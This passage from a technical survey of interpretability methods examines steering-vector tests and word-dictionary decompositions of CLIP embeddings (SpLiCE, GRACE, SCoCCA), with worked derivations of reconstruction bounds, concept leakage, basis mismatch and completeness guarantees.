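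These small differences do not establish that the vectors are equivalent, for two reasons. First, the researchers did not scale the steering vectors to length one. Adding a unit vector to a vector of length 10, for example, turns it by less than 6 degrees. Second, with 100 prompts per condition, a 95 percent confidence interval for one comparison extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate if we treat the texts as independent samples, so a single comparison cannot rule out differences larger than the threshold.

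Some results also exceeded the threshold. Across 50 random directions, the average was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in a test on different kinds of prompt. The paper attributes this to the high variance of the classifiers' scores, but d is divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance would lower d for a given difference.

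The most informative test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vectors and measured changes in the model's raw output scores, called logits. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 85 to 105 percent as much as steering did in Qwen and 54 to 84 percent as much in Llama, so these vectors are clearly not in the null space.

The paper instead emphasises that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits even more. Geometry alone would explain this if the outputs were equally sensitive in all directions. Adding a perpendicular vector of length ℓ moves the embedding by ℓ, while replacing a vector of length ℓ with a random one of the same length moves it by about √2·ℓ, so the expected ratio of the first change to the second is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The reported ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama.

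A random vector can change the outputs without changing a particular trait. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction and a perpendicular one each had a statistically insignificant effect of less than 1 point. If a perpendicular vector has no effect on the trait, adding it to the steering vector should make little difference. Small average effects don't show that every perpendicular direction is harmless, however. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that the curvature of a behavioural loss differed by factors of 50 to 3,727 between the most and least sensitive directions they estimated.

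The comparison between extraction methods is also ambiguous. The paper compared group-mean vectors with the first principal component of the embeddings and found cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, with differences in trait scores below the equivalent of d = 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions but produced similar scores. Different vectors may steer equally well, or neither may have had much effect on sentiment at that strength.

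A single trait score cannot identify a steering vector, even if J has no null space. For small changes, the score depends on v only through g·v, where g is the gradient of the score, so all vectors with the same value of g·v have the same effect on it. Measuring more outputs would narrow the possibilities, but even the full response of the outputs would only show how the later layers use a vector. The writing direction depends on how the earlier layers turn a concept in the input into a change in the embedding, so finding it requires inputs in which the concept varies separately from other concepts.

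## Decomposing embeddings over a fixed list of words

Estimating concept directions from images requires labels, suitable pairs or an assumption such as sparsity. CLIP embeds words in the same space as images, so the text embedding of "tiger" should point roughly in the direction that a tiger adds to an image embedding. An analyst can therefore use the text embeddings of a fixed list of words as the dictionary and solve only for the loadings.

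With a fixed dictionary, no matrix Q can mix the atoms, and every atom has a name from the start. But the analyst has to assume that the word directions are the concept directions and that the list leaves out nothing important.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) lists conditions under which such a decomposition exists. Each image must contain few concepts, and CLIP must ignore everything else, such as lighting. Embeddings must be linear in the concepts, and an image and a text with the same concepts must have the same embedding. The proof also requires each concept direction to equal the embedding of a word on the list. The researchers do not claim that these conditions hold exactly. To test linearity, they put two ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as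 a weighted sum of the two photographs' embeddings. The average cosine between the sum and the actual embedding was 0.76, which leaves about 42 percent of the squared length unexplained.

### From words to loadings

SpLiCE works as follows:

1. Choose the words. Bhalla and colleagues took the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of images with captions. They filtered out unsafe content and thinned the list until no two entries had a cosine above 0.9. They also dropped phrases that were equally close to the average of their two words. This left 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases.
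2. Embed each entry with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Subtract the average word embedding from every word and the average image embedding from the image, then scale all the vectors to length one.
4. Solve for sparse, non-negative loadings.
5. To rebuild the embedding, add up the weighted words, scale the sum to length one, add the average image embedding back, and rescale.

The third step corrects an offset between image and text embeddings. Before the correction, the average cosine was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. The average cosine between random pairs of unit vectors is the squared length of their mean, so about 30 percent of a typical image embedding's squared length comes from a component that all images share. Captions share a different component.

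This offset is a serious problem when loadings cannot be negative. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) calls the set of vectors that non-negative combinations of a dictionary can reach a "concept cone". The uncentred word embeddings all point in broadly the same direction, so their cone is narrow and does not contain the image embeddings. After centring, the average similarity is zero within and between the word and image embeddings. Subtracting the means makes this almost inevitable, so it does not show that the word "tiger" now points the same way as the visual concept, although Bhalla and colleagues take it as a sign of alignment.

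The fourth step minimises ½‖e − Cz‖² + λΣⱼzⱼ over non-negative loadings z, where e is the centred image embedding and C is the word dictionary. This is the same problem that FISTA solved earlier. At a solution, every word with a positive loading has an inner product of exactly λ with the unexplained remainder e − Cz, and every other word has an inner product of at most λ. A word therefore gets a positive loading only if it explains enough of what the other words leave unexplained.

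Bhalla and colleagues used penalties of about 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets, which gave 5 to 20 words per image. They justify this sparsity partly by citing research that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The number of words thus reflects what a reader can follow, and the procedure does not estimate how many concepts CLIP has encoded.

They ruled out negative loadings because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP; their average cosine after centring was 0.14. Putting "not" in front of a word gave a vector whose cosine with the original was 0.61. Allowing negative loadings improved reconstruction slightly but brought in words for things that were not in the picture.

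### Reconstruction and zero-shot accuracy

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues compared their word list with two other dictionaries of 15,000 atoms, one made of random directions and the other trained to reconstruct image or caption embeddings. They measured reconstruction by the cosine between the original and rebuilt embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images whose rebuilt embedding is closer to the text embedding of the correct class name than to that of any other class.

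The word list came close to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy and did much better than the other two dictionaries. With 20 to 35 words per image, its accuracy was 0.66 on SUN397, a set of scenes, compared with 0.67 for the original embeddings. On VOC 2007, a set of everyday objects, it was 0.83 compared with 0.92. However, the word list often reconstructed the embeddings no better than random directions did.

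The two measures can disagree this much because classification uses only part of the embedding. The choice among 100 classes depends only on the differences between the class-name embeddings, which span at most 99 of the 512 dimensions. Errors in the remaining dimensions do not affect the choice. The test also suits a dictionary of text embeddings, because the class names are represented by text embeddings too.

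Bhalla and colleagues attribute the poor reconstruction to non-semantic information in CLIP embeddings, which words should not capture. Missing words, or a mismatch between text and image directions, would also explain it. In their experiments, when more than 30 atoms were active, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better than the word list at finding the image that matched a caption, which suggests that the word list also misses some meaning.

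The word list's coverage clearly mattered on ImageNet. Many ImageNet classes are animal breeds or species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. Adding the class names to the list raised accuracy considerably, but it also made the test easier, because the dictionary then contained nearly the same vectors that the classifier uses.

### Size, detail and synonyms

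Any part of an embedding that no combination of the listed words can reproduce sets a lower bound on the reconstruction error. A short list may also contain only a general word for something specific in the image. SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider this a perfect description, since the dogs are black retrievers with poodle-like fur. But a reader who saw only the loadings could not tell whether the picture showed one unusual retriever or a retriever beside a poodle.

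The source of the words mattered little for common objects. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 10,000 words from another dataset's captions performed almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered zero-shot accuracy but left reconstruction unchanged.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, compared much larger lists. They did not decompose image embeddings. Instead, they approximated the main directions in which CLIP's attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, write their output. They used four lists:

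- 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT
- SpLiCE's 15,000 words and phrases
- WordNet, a lexical database with 153,000 entries
- ConceptNet, a multilingual graph of general knowledge with 1.35 million entries

ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions with all three selection algorithms, at 5, 10, 20 and 50 entries. Gentile and colleagues argue that SpLiCE's thinning step removes distinctions such as "cherry red" and "scarlet red", so the decomposition has to use a more general word or several less relevant ones. SpLiCE also filters out unsafe content, although CLIP has directions for nudity and violence.

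Some of ConceptNet's advantage would appear even if its entries were meaningless, because its list is longer. In CLIP's 768-dimensional space, the closest of 3,498 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given vector, and the closest of 1.35 million has a cosine of about 0.18. The comparison did not include random lists of matching size, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better words.

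Longer lists also contain more near-duplicates. Like identical atoms in an SAE, two words with the same vector can split a loading in any proportion without changing the penalty. If the vectors are nearly identical, a small change in the image can move the loading from one word to the other. SpLiCE's similarity limit of 0.9 removes only the closest pairs, and at that similarity the coherence test guarantees unique loadings only for descriptions that use a single atom. With ConceptNet, one attention-head direction was described as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background", so five atoms shared what is mostly one colour. The algorithm that produced this description is designed to favour words similar to those it has already selected.

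In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) address synonyms directly with a method called GRACE. It first computes the cosine between an image and every word. Synonyms make many of these values positive at once, so a small network multiplies each by a learned factor between 0 and 1. GRACE then converts the results into non-negative loadings that sum to one. Unlike SpLiCE, which fits each image separately, GRACE is trained on a whole dataset to preserve the similarities between images.

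To measure redundancy, Peirone and colleagues grouped the LAION words into 120 clusters, one of which contained "staring", "gazing" and "observing". With GRACE, the 25 strongest words for an image class came from a median of 16 clusters, compared with 9 when the researchers removed the learned factors. The factors thus reduced redundancy, though many of the 25 words still shared a cluster.

They also tested lists of different sizes on videos. The table shows the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between human judgments and the similarities between videos computed from the loadings. Retrieval is the percentage of sentences for which the rebuilt embeddings picked out the right clip from five different videos.

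| Word list | Words | Agreement with people | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns from captions | 2,139 | 56.3 | 82.1 |
| Verbs and nouns grouped into broader terms | 700 | 51.0 | 81.4 |
| List written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 52.3 | 80.3 |
| Full list, pruned to 90 percent of variance | 343 | 51.4 | not reported |
| Full list, pruned to 50 percent of variance | 79 | 42.1 | not reported |

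Using a less detailed word list lowered agreement with people but hardly affected retrieval. For example, the grouped list replaces "brush", "mop" and "scrub" with "clean", which is usually enough to find the right clip but not to judge how similar two videos are. Peirone and colleagues report a drop of 4.9 points with 343 words and 14.2 points with 79, although they say that pruning causes no significant loss.

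One possible reason for the drop is that the pruning keeps words that span most of the space, while GRACE's loadings cannot be negative. For example, the word vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, so a third vector (0.8, −0.6) looks redundant, but no non-negative combination of the first two can produce it.

For images, Peirone and colleagues compared the LAION list with 18,490 words from captions of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet was similar with the two lists, at 47.4 and 48.0 percent, but on a set of 102 kinds of flower it was 25.1 percent with the LAION words and 32.1 percent with the ImageNet words. They conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of list, though the choice seems to matter more for specialised subjects.

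### Whether an atom responds to its own name

A decomposition can describe an image well as a whole even if individual loadings are misleading. Zhou and Gerych checked SpLiCE's individual loadings on 3,982 photographs of 278 kinds of object. Their vocabulary shares 174 concepts with a 10,000-word version of SpLiCE's list. For each of these concepts, they counted how often the atom with that exact name had a loading of zero in images labeled as having the concept.

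On average across the concepts, the loading was zero in 92.7 percent of cases. For 41 of the 174 concepts, the atom was never active on any image with the concept. Zhou and Gerych give four examples from a separate set of development images:

| Image | Word with a loading of zero | Some of the words with the largest loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | animal | tiger, snowy, threatened, wildlife |
| Strawberry | fruit | strawberry, nutritional, produce |
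| Tortilla | edible | tortilla, recipe, pancakes |
| Stereo | electronic | stereo, radio, cassette |

The objective explains why "animal" is missing. Suppose the word "animal" has the vector (1, 0), "tiger" has (0.8, 0.6), and the image embedding equals the vector for "tiger". With any penalty λ between 0 and 1, the solution gives "tiger" a loading of 1 − λ and leaves a remainder of length λ. The inner product of "animal" with this remainder is 0.8λ, below the threshold of λ, so "animal" gets a loading of zero even though its cosine with the image is 0.8. The vector for "tiger" already contains what the image shares with "animal", so adding "animal" would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

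The penalty can also lead the decomposition to use one specific word in place of several general ones. Bhalla and colleagues note that "lemon" is a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit". If "yellow" and "fruit" had perpendicular unit vectors and "lemon" had the unit vector halfway between them, a picture matching "lemon" could be represented with a total loading of 1 using "lemon" alone, or about 1.41 using "yellow" and "fruit".

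Zhou and Gerych also measured how well each loading separates images with its concept from those without it, and found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.536. An atom that was active on 7.3 percent of the images with its concept and on none of the others would score (1 + 0.073)/2, which is also about 0.536. So the atoms are seldom active when their concept is absent, which makes a positive loading good evidence that the concept is present. A zero loading is only very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

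The audit has limits that probably raise the figure of 92.7 percent. The language model that produced the labels had access to the name of the object in each picture, so it could have inferred "edible" from the word "tortilla" without any visible sign. Zhou and Gerych also merged synonyms such as "fuzzy" and "furry" under one name and gave SpLiCE no credit for activating a synonym. Finally, at the penalty they used, SpLiCE averaged only 13.5 active words per image, while the training images averaged 22.5 labelled concepts, so it could not have covered them all. These limits do not explain the tiger case, where the label is plainly correct.

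SpLiCE is optimised to find a short list of words that together rebuild the embedding, not a detector for every word, as Zhou and Gerych acknowledge. This difference matters little to someone who wants a summary of a picture. Loadings can also track trends across a dataset. When Bhalla and colleagues applied SpLiCE to photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the loadings on "yellow" and "convertible" closely followed the actual share of such cars in each year.

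The difference matters more when an analyst deletes a concept or treats a zero coefficient as proof that the concept is absent. To remove land backgrounds from the Waterbirds images, Bhalla and colleagues had to delete "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Deleting "forest" alone could have left the same information in the other words. Deleting them all raised accuracy on images of waterbirds on land from 48 to 60 percent.

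### Aligning images and text before decomposing

SpLiCE corrects only the average offset between images and text. The image and text directions may still differ, and GRACE provides some evidence that they do. Peirone and colleagues let GRACE rotate all the word vectors together before rebuilding the embeddings. This made the rebuilt embeddings more faithful to the originals. In the video retrieval test, they reproduced 77.9 percent of the originals' results, up from 67.1 percent without the rotation. The rotation also made the loadings slightly less meaningful to people, as measured by agreement with human judgments of similarity, which fell from 53.9 to 51.0.

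*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) learns the directions from paired images and texts using canonical correlation analysis, which whitens the image and text embeddings separately and then finds pairs of directions, one in each set, whose coordinates correlate most strongly. This produces reading vectors for images. Multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the image embeddings gives writing directions, as in the formula of Haufe and colleagues, and these form the dictionary.

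The directions have no names at first. SCoCCA matches each one to a different ImageNet class by comparing the direction with the class's average image embedding. It then solves for sparse loadings as SpLiCE does, but allows negative values.

The researchers compared the methods, along with Varimax, on 500 ImageNet classes after adding the class names to SpLiCE's word list. In the table, the deletion effect is the average drop in a classifier's probability for the correct class after the researchers set that class's loading to zero. The last row shows the ten strongest atoms' share of the squared weights.

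| Measure | SCoCCA | SpLiCE | Varimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (original embeddings: 0.75) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with the original embedding | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Share of the ten strongest atoms | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Deleting a word has a small effect in SpLiCE, as we would expect if related words can stand in for it. The reconstruction comparison is less fair because SCoCCA uses many more atoms per image. SCoCCA's accuracy was highest when about half the loadings were non-zero, or roughly 250 words per image, which is far too many for a person to read. Gordon and colleagues also report a relative squared error of 0.35 for SpLiCE, but an average cosine of 0.58 implies an error of at least about 0.42, so the two figures cannot describe the same vectors.

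Varimax, which uses no text, also did much better than SpLiCE, so alignment between images and text cannot explain most of SCoCCA's advantage. Learning the directions from ImageNet images and allowing more active atoms may matter more.

Canonical correlation analysis also has a rotation problem, because rotating the whitened image and text axes together leaves the total correlation unchanged. The objective therefore identifies only the subspace that the directions span. The standard solution picks axes by ranking their correlations, much as PCA ranks variances, but this ranking doesn't ensure that each axis matches a single concept. The large deletion effect suggests that many of SCoCCA's axes do match ImageNet classes, but the theory does not explain why. SCoCCA's vocabulary is also much narrower than SpLiCE's. It contains only 500 class names, so it has no atom for "yellow" or "animal".

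## What a missing concept does to a fixed vocabulary

When a vocabulary has no atom for "yellow", a decomposition either leaves the yellow part of an embedding unexplained or attributes it to other words. Leaving it unexplained produces reconstruction error, but attributing it to other words may not, because the reconstruction can be perfect even when the loadings are wrong.

### A lower bound on the error

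Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error of any fixed vocabulary. They assume noiseless embeddings A = Z\*C\*ᵀ, where the k columns of C\* are the true concept directions and Z\* holds the true loadings of n inputs. The m columns of a second matrix, W, are the vocabulary directions. The bound depends on two quantities:

- δ is the smallest possible value of ‖WP − C\*‖ over all matrices P with m rows and k columns, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each column of WP is a weighted sum of vocabulary directions, so δ measures how much of the true directions such sums cannot reproduce.
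- σ_k(Z\*) is the smallest singular value of Z\*, which is the shortest length that Z\*v can have when v is a vector of length one. It is positive unless some concept's loadings are an exact weighted sum of the others'.

The theorem states that for any loadings Z,

‖A − ZWᵀ‖ ≥ σ_k(Z\*)δ.

The proof projects everything onto the part of the space that the vocabulary does not span. Let N be the matrix of this projection, so that NW = 0.

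1. Projecting the rows of A − ZWᵀ cannot lengthen them, and it removes ZWᵀ. The error is therefore at least ‖AN‖ = ‖Z\*(NC\*)ᵀ‖.
2. NC\* is what remains of the true directions after the best possible fit, so ‖NC\*‖ = δ.
3. Each column of (NC\*)ᵀ has k entries, and multiplying it by Z\* scales its length by at least σ_k(Z\*). Adding up the squared lengths of all the columns gives the result.

The bound can be far below the actual error because σ_k(Z\*) depends on the weakest concept, which may not be the missing one. Suppose a missing concept appears in half the images, and its direction is perpendicular to the whole vocabulary. A second concept appears independently in 1 percent of images, and the vocabulary represents it perfectly. Both concepts have loadings of 0 or 1 and directions of length one, so δ is 1 and σ_k(Z\*) is about 0.10√n. The bound corresponds to a root-mean-square error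 of 0.10 per image, but the actual error is √0.5, or about 0.71. The expression ‖Z\*(NC\*)ᵀ‖ from the first step gives the exact minimum error.

### Vocabularies that span the whole space

If the vocabulary spans the embedding space, every true direction is a weighted sum of words, so δ is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least zero. Zhao and colleagues present the theorem as a measure of the risk in SpLiCE's fixed dictionary, and state it for vocabularies with more directions than the embedding has dimensions. But SpLiCE's list of 15,000 words almost certainly contains 512 linearly independent ones, which are enough to span a 512-dimensional space. The proof also works for shorter lists, where the bound is more informative. For example, the smallest list that Peirone and colleagues tested has 79 words, which cannot span 512 dimensions.

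SpLiCE's error must therefore come mostly from something else. Bhalla and colleagues found that their word dictionary often reconstructed embeddings about as well as a dictionary of random directions did, and 15,000 random directions certainly span the space. Both dictionaries were limited to a few active atoms and no negative loadings.

These restrictions lead to a bound for each embedding separately. Its error is at least its distance to the nearest allowed combination,

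min ‖e − Wz‖ over all z ≥ 0 with at most s non-zero entries.

Without the limit on non-zero entries, this becomes the distance to the concept cone that Rocchi and colleagues define. If negative loadings are also allowed, it becomes the distance to the span, which is the only part that δ captures. Each step enlarges the set of allowed combinations, so the distance cannot increase.

A short argument, similar to the projection proof, gives a lower bound on the distance to the cone. Find a vector t of length one whose inner product with every word is zero or negative. For any non-negative loadings,

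‖e − Wz‖ ≥ t·(e − Wz) = t·e − Σⱼzⱼ(t·wⱼ) ≥ t·e,

where wⱼ is the direction of word j. For the words (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the embedding (0.8, −0.6), we can take t = (0, −1). The error is then at least 0.6, even though the two words span the plane.

Sparsity adds error even when no word is missing. Suppose an embedding combines 20 equally strong concepts with perpendicular directions, and each has its own word. The best description with 12 words has a cosine of √(12/20), or about 0.77, with the embedding. SpLiCE limits the number of words through a penalty, which can remove even more of them. If an embedding of length one combines 16 such concepts, its inner product with each word is 0.25, so a penalty of 0.25 sets every loading to zero. Concepts in real images differ in strength, and the strongest would keep nonzero loadings. Allowing negative loadings improved SpLiCE's reconstructions only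 slightly, so the limit on active words probably matters more than the ban on negative loadings.

Removing all restrictions would not make the loadings more trustworthy. For example, the words (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span the plane, but reproducing (0, 1) requires loadings of −100 and 100, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues also compared SpLiCE's reconstructions with those of their own Varimax-based method, using ImageNet validation images and two CLIP models with embeddings of 512 and 768 dimensions. With comparable numbers of concepts, their method's reconstructions had a substantially higher cosine similarity with the original embeddings. The similarity rose with the number of concepts in both models, and for a given number it was lower in the larger model. Gordon and colleagues later found a similar difference.

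The comparison does not test the theorem, since δ is almost certainly zero for SpLiCE's list. Zhao and colleagues' method has two advantages unrelated to missing words. It fits its directions to image embeddings, and the paper mentions no held-out images. It also gives each image a positive or negative loading on every concept, whereas SpLiCE uses only a few positive loadings. The result shows that fixed words with sparse, non-negative loadings lose much of the embedding, but not how much of that loss is due to the choice of words.

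### Leakage into the remaining loadings

Suppose a vocabulary has two perpendicular directions of length one, c₁ and c₂. A third concept is missing, and its direction is

c₃ = 0.6c₁ + 0.8u,

where u has length one and is perpendicular to both c₁ and c₂. An image that contains only the third concept has the embedding c₃. The best fit gives c₁ a loading of 0.6, although the first concept is absent, and leaves an error of 0.8. The missing concept has leaked into the loading of another.

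Different missing directions split differently between leakage and error:

| Missing direction | Loading on c₁ | Loading on c₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6c₁ + 0.8u | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the top row, the missing concept is perpendicular to the vocabulary. It causes the largest reconstruction error but doesn't distort the loadings, so an image containing the first and third concepts would still have the correct loadings of 1 and 0. In the bottom row, the reconstruction is perfect, but both loadings are for concepts absent from the image. An analyst therefore cannot use reconstruction error to determine whether the loadings are correct.

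In each row, the squared loadings and the squared error add up to 1. When the vocabulary directions are perpendicular, any part of a missing direction that does not appear as error appears as leakage. Adding words other than the missing concept can therefore reduce the error while increasing the leakage. When the vocabulary spans the space and the loadings are unrestricted, the missing concept leaks completely.

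If the vocabulary directions are linearly independent but not perpendicular, a missing concept with loading y changes the least-squares loadings by

y(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀc₃.

The rows of (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ are the reading vectors of the vocabulary, so leakage into a word depends on the inner product of c₃ with that word's reading vector, not with the word's own direction. For example, if the vocabulary has the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the missing direction is c₃ = (0.8, −0.6), then c₃ is perpendicular to the second word but still changes that word's loading by −0.75 and the first word's by 1.25.

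Leakage can also hide a concept that is present. If c₃ is −0.6c₁ + 0.8u, an image with a loading of 0.5 on c₁ and 1 on c₃ has a fitted loading of −0.1 on c₁. If the fit doesn't allow negative loadings, the fitted loading is zero.

Unlike the bias in group-mean directions, leakage does not require concepts to occur together, because the directions are fixed in advance. It distorts the loadings of a single image if the directions overlap. It can also create false trends across a dataset. If the share of images with the third concept rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average loading on c₁ rises by 0.24, even if the first concept has not become more common.

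A sparsity penalty reduces both leakage and correct loadings. With a penalty of 0.25, the loading of 0.6 falls to 0.35, and any leak below 0.25 disappears. This may be why SpLiCE's words were rarely active without their concept in Zhou and Gerych's audit. But the audit covered only a small part of the word list, and a missing concept could leak into any of the words outside that part.

Whether a leaked loading is a mistake depends partly on what the loading is used for. Rocchi and colleagues call a concept direction recoverable if some non-negative combination of a dictionary's atoms reproduces it, so the concept in the bottom row of the table is recoverable. If c₁ is "yellow", c₂ is "fruit" and the missing concept is "lemon", the loadings also describe the image reasonably well. But if the network has a separate direction for "lemon", the loadings do not show which concepts the network combined.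 They would also misdescribe the image if the directions overlapped without sharing a meaning.

### Words with slightly wrong directions

A vocabulary can also contain a word for every concept but give the words slightly wrong directions. Researchers in compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, call this basis mismatch. *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* (Chi, Scharf and colleagues, 2011) analyses how it affects sparsity.

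Let C hold the true directions and W the assumed ones, and let both be invertible matrices with d rows and d columns. An embedding with true loadings z then equals both Cz and Wx, where

x = W⁻¹Cz = (I + E)z.

The matrix E is zero if the assumed directions are exactly right. An analyst who sees the whole embedding can compute x exactly, but x differs from z and is usually not sparse. If no entry of E exceeds β in size, an absent concept can have a loading of up to β times the sum of the true loadings' sizes. With s concepts present, d − s are absent, so the false loadings can add up to

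(d − s)β(|z₁| + … + |z_d|).

Chi and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound and show that some errors E reach it. The bound grows in proportion to the mismatch β and, for sparse loadings, roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions d. They also derive a bound that grows similarly for the error of basis pursuit, a standard sparse-recovery method that minimises the sum of the loadings' absolute values.

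With 512 dimensions, β = 0.01 and one concept with a loading of 1, the sizes of the false loadings could add up to 5.11, over five times the true loading. But their squares would add up to only about 0.05. If the assumed directions are perpendicular, a description that keeps only the correct word therefore loses about 5 percent of the squared length. The standard recovery guarantees depend on the sum of sizes, but an analyst who reads only the few largest loadings may notice little. Mismatch does more damage when several concepts are present and their errors add up on the same absent concept.

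The mismatch is much larger in the discrete Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of tones at evenly spaced frequencies. A pure tone halfway between two of these frequencies has loadings of about 0.64 on each of its neighbours, 0.21 on each of the next two and 0.13 on each of the two after those. The loadings fall off so slowly that a single tone no longer has a sparse description.

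Word lists contain many more words than dimensions, so W has no inverse and this theorem does not apply directly. We can instead match each concept with its word and write the embedding as

e = Cz = Wz + (C − W)z.

The last term acts like noise that grows with the loadings. Herman and Strohmer (2009) call this multiplicative noise in *General Deviants*, which analyses such errors for matrices with more columns than rows. Cleaner embeddings do not reduce it, because it comes from the dictionary. Suppose a concept has a loading of 1 and its word has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. Even if the analyst selects only the correct word, its fitted loading is 0.8 and the error is 0.6. Other words may then get loadings because they explain part of this error. Bernhardt, Boyer and colleagues report in *Compressed Sensing with Basis Mismatch* that accuracy collapses under mismatch even when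 the method selects the right atoms and noise is low.

### Completeness and the meaning of concepts

An analyst may care less about the whole embedding than about the part that affects the network's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, relate the two. They split a network into the layers that produce an embedding and the later layers g that turn it into an output. They then define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

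- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt embeddings.
- Fidelity error is the distance between the outputs that g computes from the original and rebuilt embeddings.
- Model completeness error is the lowest error that any function could achieve when predicting the original outputs from the loadings alone.

Suppose g never stretches the distance between two embeddings by more than a factor L. Then

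completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of L. The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the embedding and applying g is one way to predict the output from the loadings, so the best predictor must do at least as well. The proof does not depend on how the analyst obtained the dictionary, so the result also covers a fixed vocabulary.

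Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five methods that learned 5, 25 or 50 concepts from embeddings rather than using a fixed word list. For embeddings just before the final layer, fidelity error was 25 to 27 percent of its bound. One stage earlier, where the network has separate embeddings for 49 image locations, it was 9 to 11 percent. The bound is calculated as if all the error lay in the direction to which g is most sensitive, but most of it lay in less sensitive directions. At the earlier stage, errors at different locations also partly cancelled when the network averaged across the image. Replacing g with functions fitted to the loadings lowered the output error by at most about 9 percent.

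The bound is also a poor guide to zero-shot accuracy. If g computes an image embedding's inner products with 1,000 class-name embeddings whose average cosine with one another is 0.3, L is at least √300, or about 17. L is this large because the class-name embeddings share a common direction. An error along that direction changes all the scores by similar amounts, so it has little effect on which class scores highest.

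A set of concepts can be complete even when its loadings are attributed to the wrong concepts. If the missing direction is 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂, the loadings reproduce the embedding and the output exactly, but they belong to two concepts that are absent. Leakage can even improve completeness. Suppose the first concept always has a loading of 1 when present and never occurs with the third, whose direction is 0.6c₁ + 0.8u. A function fitted to the loadings could then use a loading of 0.6 on c₁ to detect the third concept and predict the output, although that loading is still labelled as the first concept.

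The same problem affects attributions, which divide an output among the concepts. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is linear in the loadings and g is linear apart from a constant, three common attribution rules give identical contributions, which add up, together with a baseline, to the output for the rebuilt embedding. Suppose a class score equals the embedding's coordinate along c₁ minus 0.75 times its coordinate along c₂. An image whose embedding is the missing concept's direction, 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂, then scores zero. The attributions are 0.6 for the first concept and −0.6 for the second, which correctly add up to zero even though neither concept is present. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not establish what the concepts mean.

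### Residuals, learned atoms and larger vocabularies

The simplest way to remove reconstruction error is to keep the unexplained part as a residual r, so that e = Wz + r. Multidimensional concept discovery, an earlier method that Kůr and colleagues include in their framework, does this by treating the residual subspace as an additional concept. Rocchi and colleagues note that some concept bottleneck models, which predict labels from concept scores, also include a residual connection.

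Keeping the residual preserves the network's output but does not correct the loadings. In the example with c₃ = 0.6c₁ + 0.8u, the first concept still has a loading of 0.6 and the residual is 0.8u. An analyst who deletes the first concept from this embedding therefore removes part of the third. A classifier with a residual connection can also rely on the residual, in which case the concept scores explain less of its decision.

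The residual can help an analyst find the missing concept. It points along u, which has a cosine of only 0.8 with c₃, but its coordinate along u is 0.8y₃, where y₃ is the third concept's loading. When y₃ is uncorrelated with the other loadings, the covariance between this coordinate and the embeddings is a multiple of c₃, by the same conversion that turns a probe into a writing direction. The analyst can add this direction to the vocabulary and fit the loadings again, which removes the leak. The residual must come from a fit without a sparsity penalty, because the penalty leaves part of every active word in the residual.

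This repair has limits. If the third concept tends to occur with the first, the estimate includes some of c₁. If several concepts are missing, their residuals mix, and separating them requires assuming independence, sparsity or another property used to learn dictionaries. If unrestricted loadings reproduce every embedding exactly, there is no residual to examine.

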